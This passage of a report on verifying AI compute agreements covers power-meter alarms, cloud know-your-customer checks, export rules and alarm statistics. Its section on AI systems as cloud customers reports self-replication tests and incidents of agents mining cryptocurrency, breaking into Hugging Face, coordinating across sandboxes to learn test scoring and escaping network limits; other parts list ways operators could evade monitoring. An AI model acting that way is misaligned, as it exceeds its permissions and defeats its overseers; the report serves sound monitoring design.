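Three substations with a correlation of 0.8 would score 0.87, compared with 0.33 if they were independent. The method works with one reading a second because it looks for episodes lasting 10 to 30 seconds, not the faster rhythm that Kimpson and colleagues track. But Chaudhary and colleagues tested it on a simulated grid and assumed that the operator knew which substations served data centres. A hidden 6 MW site would probably share its substation with many other customers, whose demand could mask its signal.

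Once investigators have identified a building from satellite images or electricity records, a utility could measure the power drawn through its supply line twice a second without going inside. This could help a government investigate a private company on its own territory, but it would be less useful against a rival government that controls both the building and the utility.

At declared sites, a meter could support a much more specific trigger. Two governments could agree that certain data centres will run only inference, and that a persistent training rhythm at any of them will entitle the other side to an explanation and an inspection. An undisguised run might set off the alarm in ten minutes, while the imagined building needs seven hours to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The rhythm alone would not justify a harsher response, because it could have an innocent cause and false alarms would become more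 frequent as the number of monitored sites grew.

Chip counters could be useful sooner in commercial data centres, where the suspect is often a customer rather than the owner. A customer who rents chips normally controls only the programs that run on them. The cloud company can read the counters itself, so it could use Rahman and Tajdari's classifier without waiting for tamper-proof hardware.

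## Checking cloud customers and unauthorised use by AI systems

The owner of a data centre knows who is renting its chips, which no satellite or power meter can show. Suppose the imagined building belongs to a cloud company that has declared all 100,000 chips, and the site passes every check on hardware, construction and electricity. Only the company's staff have the records to notice that one tenant, a two-year-old firm with a dozen employees and no product, is renting 40,000 of the chips.

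### What a provider can see without reading a customer's data

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, set out what cloud companies already collect, based on interviews and the privacy policies of large and small providers:

| Information | Examples | Do providers have it? | Can a customer falsify it? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Customer | Name, billing address, card details, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
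| Billing | Type and number of chips, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
| Cluster | Power use, traffic between servers | Yes | Only by changing the work, which probably slows it down |
| Single server | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some do | Only by changing the work, which probably slows it down |
| The work itself | Code, training data, settings | No | Does not apply |

Billing records are the most dependable evidence because the provider measures its own hardware. They also give an upper limit on how much training a customer could have done.

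At 40% utilisation, and at an assumed rent of $2 an hour for an H100, the treaty limits correspond to these bills:

| Training run | H100-hours | H100s needed for 90 days | Rent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 690,000 | 320 | $1.4 million |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 6.9 million | 3,200 | $14 million |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 69 million | 32,000 | $140 million |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 690 million | 320,000 | $1.4 billion |

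A provider can therefore rule out a large training run for nearly all of its customers from their invoices. For the few that remain, the invoice doesn't show what the chips were doing. A company that used 32,000 chips for 90 days to answer customers' questions would get the same bill as one that used them to train a model.

Heim and colleagues suggest four signs of frontier training: tens of thousands of chips on a fast network, a fairly constant workload, regular patterns of data exchange between chips, and little traffic to the outside world. A public chatbot, by contrast, exchanges messages with its users all day. In 2024 they thought providers could probably recognise large training runs from these signs, although they listed evasion as an open problem. The signs have since become less reliable, because the inference in reinforcement learning doesn't need all the chips to work in step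 and may look like ordinary service to customers.

### Turning the records into a report

Know-your-customer (KYC) rules would oblige a provider to use these records. Banks already have such duties, and Heim and colleagues propose something similar for the small number of customers who rent enough chips to train a frontier model. In practice it might work like this:

1. A customer asks for more linked chips, or for longer, than a limit set by the regulator.
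2. The provider verifies the customer's identity and finds out who ultimately owns the company.
3. The customer declares what the chips are for.
4. The provider compares the declaration with its billing and cluster data.
5. If they don't match, the provider asks for an explanation, as a bank would for a strange payment, and reports the case if the answer is unconvincing.
6. The provider limits or cuts off the customer's access if the regulator requires it.

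The tenant with 40,000 chips would need 72 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP. If it had said it was running a chatbot, but its chips were working in step with almost no outside traffic, a provider that reviewed large accounts every month would notice in time to intervene. However, the tenant would reach the strictest limit, 10²⁴ FLOP, in 17 hours. A monthly review would be too slow to enforce that limit, so the provider would have to question the tenant before handing over the chips.

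President Biden's executive order on AI of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to write a rule of this kind. It would make American cloud companies identify their foreign customers and report any who trained a highly capable model, with 10²⁶ operations as the provisional threshold. The department proposed the rule in January 2024. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend it to domestic customers, because an American company could train a dangerous model too. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the department had finalised the rule. The requirement to report AI training lost its legal basis, but the identity checks kept part of theirs because they also rested on an order about foreign hackers that Trump had issued in 2021.

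### The law on renting chips from abroad

Since then, American policy has concentrated on the narrower question of whether Chinese companies may rent the chips they are not allowed to buy. After export controls tightened in October 2023, it appeared they could. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), and data centres there sold computing time to customers in China.

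The Shanghai start-up INF Tech gained use of about 2,300 Nvidia chips in Indonesia under a contract worth around $100 million, according to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarised in Telepolis.pl's *USA przykręcają śrubę Chinom. To ich zaboli*. The Indonesian operator bought the chips only after finding the Chinese customer. A chip registry would have correctly listed the chips as Indonesian.

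The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 by 369 votes to 22. It would let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control office, apply its licensing rules and penalties to remote use of controlled chips as well as to their shipment. Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026) notes that BIS did not then treat cloud services as exports. Senators Dave McCormick and Ron Wyden had introduced a Senate version in December 2025, and IAPS's *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* criticises that version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. The Senate had not passed the Act by 17 November 2026, as ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips* reports. If it does not become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters would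 have to reintroduce it.

*Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), an interim rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, took effect on 19 November. Anyone who exports or transfers advanced AI chips now needs a licence if they know that the chips will go to a data centre that rents a significant amount of computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to those companies' subsidiaries. If a data centre takes on such customers later, its owner or operator needs a licence for the change. Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence within 90 days if they want to keep serving them.

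The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its arithmetic. This equals about 750 H100s, according to a TechCrunch calculation cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A customer with 750 H100s would need 39 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP and more than ten years to reach 10²⁶, so the rule applies to customers far too small to train a frontier model. INF Tech's reported 2,300 chips, which are also faster than H100s, would be at least three times the threshold.

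The rule's treatment of missing customer information is more relevant to an alarm. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that BIS expects chip sellers to obtain and keep records of a data centre's own customer checks, including who directly or indirectly owns each customer. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the seller must treat this as a red flag and resolve it before going ahead. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) goes further, warning sellers that the law will presume they know of a prohibited use. This is close to treating unexplained compute as a trigger, because a missing explanation has consequences even if nobody can prove what the chips are for. But the consequence is a blocked sale, which doesn't affect chips the data centre already has.

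In other respects, the rule is a poor warning system. It depends on where the customer's parent company is based, so a customer with an American or British parent could rent all 100,000 chips in a Malaysian building without reaching the threshold. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", which choose what to show people in online shops and on social media. These can run on the same chips as a language model, so a customer could claim the exemption for a cluster that was training a language model. The provider would need cluster data or chip counters to check the claim.

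The rule may not survive a court challenge either. BIS had previously advised that providing computing capacity fell outside its regulations, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that BIS had also supported the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it assumed it needed new powers. BIS now maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals.

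Nvidia has set a looser limit of its own, telling customers that it will not supply anyone who rents out more than half of their chips to Chinese companies. A cloud company with 200,000 chips could still rent 100,000 to a single Chinese customer, enough to fill the imagined building. The nearest equivalent outside the United States is in Malaysia, where the trade minister said in November that data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. Those figures would help count chips and find sites, but they would not identify the tenants.

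### How a customer could avoid notice

A customer can stay below each provider's threshold by dividing its work among several companies. Renting 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers would give it 7,000, enough to reach 10²⁵ FLOP in 41 days if the slow links between sites didn't delay training. BIS counts "linked data centers" together. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes these as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole. Ten sites running one training job might fit that description, but if the customer connected them itself, none of the providers would know about the other nine.

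Heim and colleagues recommend that providers report in a standard form so that a regulator can combine their figures. This works if a customer uses the same name on every contract, but one who set up ten shell companies would look like ten small customers unless somebody traced their owners. Banks sometimes commission intelligence reports on the people behind a high-risk client, and Heim and colleagues think cloud companies may need to do the same when a well-funded customer is trying to hide. Cloud companies could afford this for a few dozen very large accounts, but it would be much harder for the thousands of customers who rent a few hundred chips each.

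Resellers make the end users of chips harder to identify. If a cloud company rents 5,000 chips to a broker who rents them to five start-ups, the cloud company's records show only the broker. The BIS rule covers this kind of indirect access, but someone along the chain has to ask who the end users are and get an honest answer. The provider could use its network records as a partial check, even without knowing who the tenants are. If chips rented under five different names exchange data at every step as a single cluster, the tenants are probably working on one job.

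These checks depend on the provider being independent of the suspect. Several leading AI developers are cloud companies themselves or close partners of one. When Google trains a model on its own chips, there is no outside customer to identify. Heim and colleagues argue that the rules should cover this case, so that a company can't escape them by calling its work internal, but the company would then be reporting on itself. A state-owned provider working on a state project has even less reason to raise an alarm, and a classified contract could legally prevent a private provider from doing so.

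KYC records may also be harder to obtain when the cloud provider is based in a rival's country. The United States and China both have laws that can compel their companies to hand over data stored abroad, so a cloud company's own government may be able to obtain its KYC records when the other government may not. If Washington announced that an American cloud company's records pointed to a secret Chinese project, Beijing would have no independent way to check.

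Privacy limits what honest providers can report. Detailed usage records can reveal how large a company's next model is or when it will be ready, even if they include none of its code or data. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers keep most of the detail themselves, give regulators summaries, and release more only in response to a legal request or a suspected violation. They also expect customers to move to countries with weaker rules if only a few governments impose checks. Lawful customers who value secrecy might move to avoid the checks, just as violators might, so a sudden shift of business to a lightly regulated country would be weak evidence of a violation.

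### Who runs the data centres outside the United States

A government can most easily demand customer records from companies based in its territory, so it matters who operates the world's data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2025) compiles public information on 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion. It uses the money invested as a rough substitute for computing capacity because capacity figures are unpublished for most projects.

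| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| American company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Company or body from the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | Negligible | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies run fewer than a fifth of the projects but nearly half by value, because they operate the most expensive ones. The US government could in principle use these companies to enforce KYC rules on chips that have already left the country, which export controls on new chips cannot do. Richardson and colleagues distinguish this legal claim from actual control, which also depends on whether the company cooperates and what the host government allows. A host government that built a data centre to keep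 its data out of American hands might object strongly to American reporting rules.

The bottom row matters most to anyone following up an anomaly. In more than half of the projects, public sources did not name an operator, so an outside investigator would not know whom to ask about the tenants. Most of these operators are probably not secret. A press release may name the investor but not the company that will run the site, and the host government presumably knows who the operator is. Still, "no known operator" describes hundreds of ordinary projects, so it cannot serve as a warning sign by itself.

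The percentages are rough. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before much of the recent building boom. The researchers found projects with an AI search tool and checked the results by hand, a method that favours projects with press coverage. Some governments also deliberately under-report their computing projects, and the researchers think the Chinese figures are probably too low. The zero for Chinese companies' share of AI investment should be read as a gap in the public record, given how many chips China is known to have.

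### Following the money

If customer records are missing or false, payments may still leave a trace. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists financial intelligence among ten ways to detect a violation. Banks would flag large or unusual purchases of AI hardware and watch payments to chipmakers, and investigators would compare the results with customs data. Governments could do this without the suspect country's consent, at least for payments that pass through banks they regulate.

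The model for these checks is the system against money laundering. American banks must file a suspicious activity report with the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network when a transaction looks suspicious. Wasil and colleagues describe a case from the early 2010s in which one such report led investigators to an international bribery scheme, resulting in several arrests and the seizure of more than $100 million. The case shows that a bank's report can expose a well-hidden scheme, but not how many schemes the banks missed.

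Financial monitoring should work best for large purchases. At the $31,000 a chip implied by the MIRI draft, 100,000 H100s would cost $3.1 billion, and few companies without a known business can explain spending that much. But renting enough chips to reach 10²⁴ FLOP would cost only about $1.4 million at the price assumed above. Companies make payments of that size every day, and the bank would see that the money went to a cloud company but not what it was for.

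Wasil and colleagues name shell companies as the obvious way to evade such monitoring. A government could also evade it by paying for a secret project through its own banks. An investigator would therefore want to combine payment records with sources such as company registers, import data, building permits and job advertisements. A shell company that bought no chips but leased a warehouse, ordered a large transformer and advertised for network engineers would look more suspicious than its bank account alone suggested. But the same evidence would fit a cryptocurrency mine, or an ordinary cloud start-up avoiding its competitors' attention.

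### When the customer is an AI system

An AI system could also get its own computing power by becoming a cloud customer. It would need money, an account and a way past the identity checks. *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024), by Joshua Clymer, Hjalmar Wijk and Beth Barnes, found no decisive barrier to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) copying themselves until they could do the work of thousands or even millions of people. It was published by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. The agents might earn money through online fraud, use it to buy chips and spread themselves over many clusters that the authorities would struggle to find.

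Large criminal businesses could afford to rent thousands of AI chips. At $2 per H100 per hour, $100 million would rent about 5,700 H100s for a year, enough to do about 7 × 10²⁵ FLOP, or roughly a sixth of what Grok-3 took to train. The cluster would be smaller than the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which satellite searches become dependable, and it would probably be spread across several declared buildings, so customer checks would be one of the few ways to notice it.

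*RepliBench* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), tests whether models have the skills to replicate themselves. It divides self-replication into smaller tasks, including obtaining money and computing power, copying a model's weights and keeping the copy running. Given ten attempts at each task, the best of the five models succeeded at least half the time in 15 of 20 groups of tasks, and in 9 of 20 when AISI used only the hardest version of each. The models could rent servers from a cloud company, but they struggled to pass KYC checks and to set up copies that would keep running. AISI concluded that none of them was yet a credible threat.

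That result suggests that identity checks were a real obstacle in early 2025, but it is weak evidence about current models. By the end of that year, AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* put the best success rates on its replication tests at about 60%, up from 5% in 2023, and much more capable models have come out since. But the tests measured separate skills in controlled conditions, which is easier than doing everything in sequence while someone tries to stop the system. If a person opened the account on the AI system's behalf, the provider would have a genuine passport on file and a customer who could answer questions by telephone.

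### What happened in the known incidents

In each publicly known incident, the AI system misused computing power or network access that its developer had already given it, rather than renting a cluster.

The case closest to unexplained compute use appears in *Let It Flow* (2025), a technical paper on an AI agent called ROME from a team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba. The team received a burst of security alerts from its training servers and first suspected an ordinary break-in. When the developers compared the times of the alerts with their training records, they found that the agent had opened a connection to an outside machine and used some of the chips to mine cryptocurrency, although no one had asked it to do either. No outside investigator has confirmed the developers' account.

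A firewall raised those alerts because of the network traffic. The chips were already assigned to the team and would have been busy anyway, so the bill and the building's electricity use may have looked normal. The team used records of computing activity only afterwards, to work out which process was responsible. The developers gave no figure for the diverted compute, but it can't have exceeded the capacity of their own training servers.

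The largest incident began in an OpenAI security test. Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI determined that its agents had probably carried it out, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). METR's separate investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, and their main aim seems to have been to learn how the test was scored.

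The victim had therefore made the attack public before OpenAI traced it to its own agents. OpenAI was paying for the chips and had a legitimate reason to run the agents, so a report of total chip-hours would have shown a security test in progress. The agents also used little computing by the standards of training. If each of the 1,200 agents produced 100 tokens a second for three days without a break, using a model with 500 billion active parameters, they would have used about 3 × 10²² FLOP at two operations per parameter per token. The imagined building could do that in 13 minutes. Reading long messages and files might multiply the total several times, but it would still be a tiny fraction of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

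Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests that were set up incorrectly. According to the Anadolu Agency, the tests date back to April, and harmful software published by one model ran on 15 outside systems. Anthropic announced a fourth incident in September. As at OpenAI, the models were running on chips that their developer had assigned to a test. The 15 outside systems are the only computing resources mentioned in the agency's report that the model had no permission to use, and they are far too few to train a large model.

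AISI's own case took place entirely in simulation, so no real company lost any computing power. The Next Web reported in September that AISI tested an early version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with some safeguards switched off. The model completed an attack on targets outside its assignment in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model. The testers could see this because they controlled the whole environment. The result still shows that a model can go beyond its instructions often enough for a developer to plan for it.

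On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run got around a network restriction and sent questions to an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India. OpenAI stopped the run. The agent had technically used another company's chips without permission, but only for as long as it took to answer a few questions, and it would have looked like any other user to that company.

An alarm set at 10,000 undeclared chips would have missed all of these incidents, and so would the BIS threshold of 750. Developers could set a much more sensitive alarm internally because they know which jobs they have scheduled. If the scheduler has assigned 1,000 chips to training but the training program accounts for the work of only 950, they can investigate the other 50. This check might have caught the mining sooner, but it would not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, because those agents were running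 in their assigned test and only their network traffic and messages were out of place.

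## Working out how far an alarm can be trusted

A check that runs continuously, whether on a job scheduler, a cloud account or a power line, will sometimes raise a false alarm. Suppose inspectors install the power meter that Kimpson and colleagues propose at 1,000 data centres whose owners have promised to run only inference. A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day at each innocent site, or about 2,900 a day across 1,000 such sites. No inspectorate could follow up that many, and an owner who was training a model could dismiss the alarm as another false one.

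### Betting against an honest site

Kimpson and colleagues lower the number by multiplying the evidence from successive windows and waiting until the product passes 1,000. The rule works like a gambler who starts with $1 and, in every window, bets everything that the site is training a model. If the window scores in the top 1% of training-free recordings, the money grows fivefold. A score at the edge of the top quarter returns the stake, and anything lower loses up to half of it. At a site where no training is happening, each dollar bet returns one dollar on average. The alarm sounds if the gambler ever holds $1,000.

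Fair bets don't make gamblers richer on average. If a million gamblers each start with $1, bet against a different innocent site and stop at $1,000, then on average no more than 1,000 of them, or one in a thousand, can reach $1,000, because they start with only $1 million between them. The mathematician Jean Ville published the general result in 1939. *Real-time Program Evaluation using Anytime-valid Rank Tests* (2025) gives the special case that the chance of ever doubling your money in a series of fair bets is at most 50%. Because the limit covers the whole series, inspectors can check the total after every window for years and should still expect at most about one false alarm in all from 1,000 innocent sites.

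The three false alarms in 2,000 simulated days roughly agree with this limit, though with so few events the true rate could be anywhere from 0.05% to 0.44%.

The alarm becomes slower to go off the longer an honest site is observed, and the limit doesn't reflect this delay. The gambler loses money in most windows at an honest site, and typically has about 10⁻²⁴ of a dollar left after one innocent day. An undisguised training run would set off the alarm in ten minutes if it began on the first day, in an hour and a half if it began on the second, and in about 39 hours if it began after 30 innocent days.

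Inspectors could give the gambler a new dollar every morning, but each one carries a 0.1% risk of a false alarm, so 1,000 sites could produce one false alarm a day. A better method is to divide the first dollar among bets that start on different days, with half for the first day, a sixth for the second, a twelfth for the third and so on. The total never exceeds $1, so the original limit on false alarms holds, and an undisguised run that began on day 30 would set off the alarm in about 20 minutes. Disguised runs would take longer to catch than with a full dollar, and nobody has tested how much longer.

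If inspectors knew when they would stop watching, they could also lower the $1,000 threshold. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the threshold is stricter than necessary over any fixed period, but that inspectors who lower it and then watch past the end date may lose control of the false-alarm rate. The reduction may be small, since *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) describes Ville's limit as "quite tight" in practice. A ban on training has no natural end date, so the $1,000 threshold suits it better.

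All this assumes that the score in one innocent window is unrelated to the score in the next. Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that false alarms at a real site could cluster, for example when a background load lasts for weeks. If a lawful job kept producing scores at the top-1% mark, the gambler would pass $1,000 in 25 minutes.

### How often an alarm is right

A low false-alarm rate does not mean that most alarms are true. That also depends on the base rate, the share of the sites that are hiding a training run. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, combines the two:

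chance that an alarm is right = true alarms ÷ (true alarms + false alarms)

If one in 1,000 sites hides a run, 10 of every 10,000 sites would have one. The test catches 87% of runs that use the strongest disguise, so if all 10 used it, the test would flag 8.7 of them on average. It would also flag about 10 of the 9,990 sites with no hidden run. About 47% of the alarms would then be correct.

Investigators might also have a second source of evidence, such as contractors' reports that a site is doing work its owner has not declared. If they received such reports for about half of the guilty sites and one in 20 of the innocent ones, a report would be ten times as likely for a guilty site as for an innocent one. Of the flagged sites, about 4.4 guilty ones and 0.5 innocent ones would also have a report, so an alarm backed by a report would be right about 90% of the time.

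| Base rate | True alarms per 10,000 sites | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right | With the second source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 87 | 10 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 8.7 | 10 | 47% | 90% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.87 | 10 | 8% | 47% |

Catching more violators would make the alarms only slightly more believable. With a base rate of one in 1,000, a perfect catch rate would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 47% to only 50%. Cutting false alarms tenfold would raise that share to 90%, or to 86% if the catch rate fell to 60% as a result.

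Nobody has measured any of the inputs at a real data centre:

- **False-alarm rate (0.1%).** This is a mathematical limit that holds if the windows are independent. Using the ends of the simulation's range instead, an alarm in the middle row would be right between 17% and 64% of the time.
- **Catch rate (87%).** Kimpson and colleagues measured this on 200 simulated runs, each observed for one day.
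- **Second source (ten times likelier).** This is a guess. No one knows how often contractors report innocent sites.
- **Base rate.** This is also a guess, and it has the largest effect on the result.

Writers on nuclear weapons have had to guess the base rate too. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (2025) assumes that each of ten states has a 0.5% chance a year of starting a secret weapons programme, which makes the chance that at least one does about 5%. It defends the 0.5% figure partly because it reproduces the IAEA's assessed detection probability of about 90%. If there were likewise a 5% chance that a hidden run took place at one of 1,000 monitored data centres in a given year, the base rate would be one in 20,000. An alarm would then be right about 4% of the time, or 30% with the second source.

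The base rate also depends on the monitoring. If operators believe that the meters work, anyone planning a secret run will avoid the metered sites, so a larger share of the alarms there will be false. The share will be smaller if investigators choose sites because of a tip. If one in 100 of the chosen sites hosts a secret run, an alarm from the same meter is right 90% of the time. An alarm is therefore stronger evidence at a site already under suspicion than in a survey of every data centre, provided that the suspicion did not come from something the meter would also pick up.

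### When two sources share one mistake

The 90% for two sources in the middle row holds only if innocent sites that set off the meter are no more likely than other innocent sites to prompt a contractor's report. This is doubtful, because a company that tests its models in large batches may draw power in a rhythm like that of training, and the same tests could lead a contractor to report undeclared work. If such testing caused a tenth of the false alarms and always produced a report, the second source would raise the 47% only to 75%. If it caused half of them, the second source would lower the 47% to 45%, because reports would be slightly more common at the falsely flagged sites than at the guilty ones.

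More readings don't remove this kind of error. At a site with a persistent lawful rhythm, the gambler's game is no longer fair, and the gambler will reach $1,000 however unlikely that seemed. If 1% of innocent sites had such a rhythm, the test would flag about 11 in every 1,000 innocent sites. With a base rate of one in 1,000, an alarm would then be right only 7% of the time.

Estimates of a site's size can share an error in a simpler way. 404 Media reports that Epoch AI's researchers infer a site's power from its cooling equipment, then use that figure to estimate computing capacity and cost. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of IT power, 199,000 H100-equivalents and a capital cost of $9.0 billion. If the power figure were 1.4 times too high, which is within the uncertainty Epoch AI reports for its estimates, the true figures would be about 169 MW, 142,000 H100-equivalents and, if cost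 rises in line with power, $6.4 billion. An investigator who treated the three estimates as separate evidence would be counting the same inference from the cooling equipment three times.

The Federation of American Scientists describes satellite imagery as an additional layer of "independent information" that can support existing lists of data centres. Imagery is independent evidence that a building exists, since a mistake in a press release doesn't affect a photograph, but it is less independent as evidence of capacity. Epoch AI's Omaha estimate combines images, the cooling model, regulatory filings and assumptions about chips. Its researchers adjusted the cooling model to fit other capacity estimates, so agreement between the image and the permit is partly a product of the method.

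*Verifying International Agreements on AI* is more hopeful about combining methods. It proposes six "largely independent" layers: security features in chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. If each layer missed 13% of violations independently of the others, two together would miss 1.7% and all six would miss about one in 200,000. But three of the six depend on people. A government that picks a small, loyal staff weakens both the whistleblower programme and the interviews, and the paper rates the effectiveness of both as unclear.

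An operator can also plan to deceive several layers of monitoring at once. It could schedule training during a declared period of batch testing, file a permit for the extra cooling equipment and give the staff a cover story that matches both. Each source would then confirm the others. The main obstacle is the number of people involved, since deceiving more layers generally takes more accomplices. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists who would know about a hidden cluster: researchers, officials, builders, maintenance and security staff, suppliers, lawyers, accountants and any specialists needed to defeat the technical checks. If each person independently had a 1% chance of reporting the project in a year, the chance of at least one report would be 39% with 50 people and 87% with 200. The 1% is invented, however, and people chosen for their loyalty would not act independently of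 one another.

Koopmanschap and Barten think it is hard to estimate the combined strength of all the detection methods from public information. Until someone tests the methods together on the same sites, multiplying their separate success rates will overstate what they can do.

### Baselines that move

Alarms based on electricity use or chip counts are also hard to set because the normal level keeps changing. Epoch AI projects that the Omaha site will grow from 237 MW of IT power in September 2026 to 395 MW in the third quarter of 2028. The extra 158 MW is more than the whole load of the imagined building, so an analyst who compared the 2028 readings with a 2026 baseline would find a data centre's worth of unexplained power use even though nothing was wrong. If the growth were steady, an alarm set 10% above the baseline would go off after three or four months of lawful construction.

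The number of H100-equivalents per megawatt changes even faster. Omaha's projected 904,000 H100-equivalents in 2028 would give it about 2,290 per megawatt, compared with 840 now. For an undeclared site with 109 MW of IT power, the current ratio gives about 92,000 H100-equivalents and the 2028 ratio about 250,000. The site ought to be declared in either case, but an investigator using the wrong ratio to estimate how long a forbidden run would take could be wrong by a factor of almost three.

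Lawful training runs are also becoming more common. Epoch AI projects that the number of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP will rise from a few in 2025 to over 200 by 2030, and warns that a threshold at that level could become difficult to operate. A secret run would be harder to pick out among 200 declared ones than among a few.

Part of the apparent growth comes from better searching. The estimated coverage of Epoch AI's database tripled in the year to November 2026. A site new to the database may have been running for years, so its appearance there is not an anomaly.

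Late construction can hide an undeclared data centre. Suppose a power company expects ten new data centres of 130 MW each this year, a total of 1,300 MW, but three are late. The other seven draw 910 MW. An undeclared site of the same size would raise the total to 1,040 MW, which is still well below the forecast and so gives no reason to investigate. The opening of Khazna's Ajman site, for example, slipped by more than a year. The opposite error is also possible, because a site that starts up before its paperwork is complete can look like a violation.

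An operator could exploit this by announcing an expansion it does not mean to build and using the gap for something else. A search based on regional totals would miss this, but one that compared each building with its own permit and meter might catch it.

The baseline for chips in China is especially uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smuggled chips make up about a third of the country's total compute. Documented cases alone account for nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents, about a quarter of the compute China bought legally or produced itself, and the true number is probably higher. An accuser who relied on the national total could not tell a new secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents from chips smuggled in years ago.

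Governments could reduce the problem by agreeing on a forecast of normal use for each site and updating it every few months from permits and meter readings. A cap on new construction would help more, because the baseline would hardly change. Without a cap, governments disputing an anomaly would often first disagree about what the normal level was.

### How sure to be before acting

A stricter alarm produces fewer false accusations but misses more runs. Raising Kimpson and colleagues' threshold from 1,000 to 10,000 would cut the limit on chance false alarms to one in 10,000 sites. It would delay the alarm by only five minutes for an undisguised run with the highest possible scores. Nearly all the longer delays and additional missed runs would involve disguised runs, because their evidence builds up slowly or not at all.

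To reduce false alarms from known equipment, Kimpson and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from gravitational-wave research, where scientists catalogue the frequencies that their own instruments produce and discard any signal that matches. Inspectors could keep a similar list for each data centre. But an operator who knew the list could hide its training by setting the pace to match any frequency on it.

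How much certainty to demand depends on what will happen next. It makes sense to act when the expected cost of missing a run is greater than the expected cost of responding wrongly:

act if the probability of a hidden run > 1 ÷ (1 + r)

where r is the cost of missing a run divided by the cost of a wrongful response. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* sets out a series of increasingly severe responses to ambiguous findings. The values of r below are invented to show how the required probability rises.

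| Response | What it involves | r | Act above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Request for clarification | Questions to the operator | 100 | 1% |
| Focused investigation | More sampling, interviews and surveillance of the suspect site | 20 | 5% |
| More intrusive checks | More people examine the operator's declarations, and possibly its code | 4 | 20% |
| Precautionary pause | Switching off some or all of the operator's clusters | 1 | 50% |
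| Penalty | Full or partial sanctions | 0.11 | 90% |

With these values, a power-meter alarm would justify a focused investigation even if only one site in 10,000 were guilty, because the alarm would have an 8% chance of being right, which is above the 5% threshold for that step. If one site in 1,000 were guilty, the alarm would justify intrusive checks but fall just short of justifying a pause. A penalty would require a base rate near one in 100 and a second source, or stronger evidence than either source provides. Governments could therefore agree on the early steps even if their estimates of the base rate differed by a factor of ten or more, but that disagreement would probably prevent them from agreeing on the later steps.

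If an alarm is false, shutting down 100,000 H100s for a week would cost about $34 million in lost rent at $2 an hour per chip, and would also harm customers and the agreement. The harm from a missed run is much harder to estimate. The AI Futures Project's *Plan A* post on further research (2026) gives a best guess that ten times less compute makes AI's improvement of itself six times slower, with an 80% range of 3.5 to 8. If this holds for hidden projects, inspectors have weeks to question the owner of a small cluster. The post attributes most of the uncertainty to disagreement about how fast software is improving now, which inspecting a building would not resolve.

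A violator might try to keep every violation too ambiguous to punish. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests deterring this with a partial penalty, or with a full one imposed only some of the time. Innocent operators who happened to set off alarms would also face these penalties, so the parties would need to count repeated alarms with the same known cause as one.

An operator's response to a request for clarification can serve as a second source of evidence. Suppose 95% of innocent operators could document the reason for an alarm, but only half of guilty ones could. With the base rate at one in 1,000, a failure to answer would raise the probability of a hidden run from 47% to 90%, while a satisfactory answer would lower it only to 31%. If guilty operators could produce documents as often as innocent ones, the answer would not change the probability, and inspectors would have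 to ask for evidence that is harder to fake.

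## Ruling out ordinary and secret government projects

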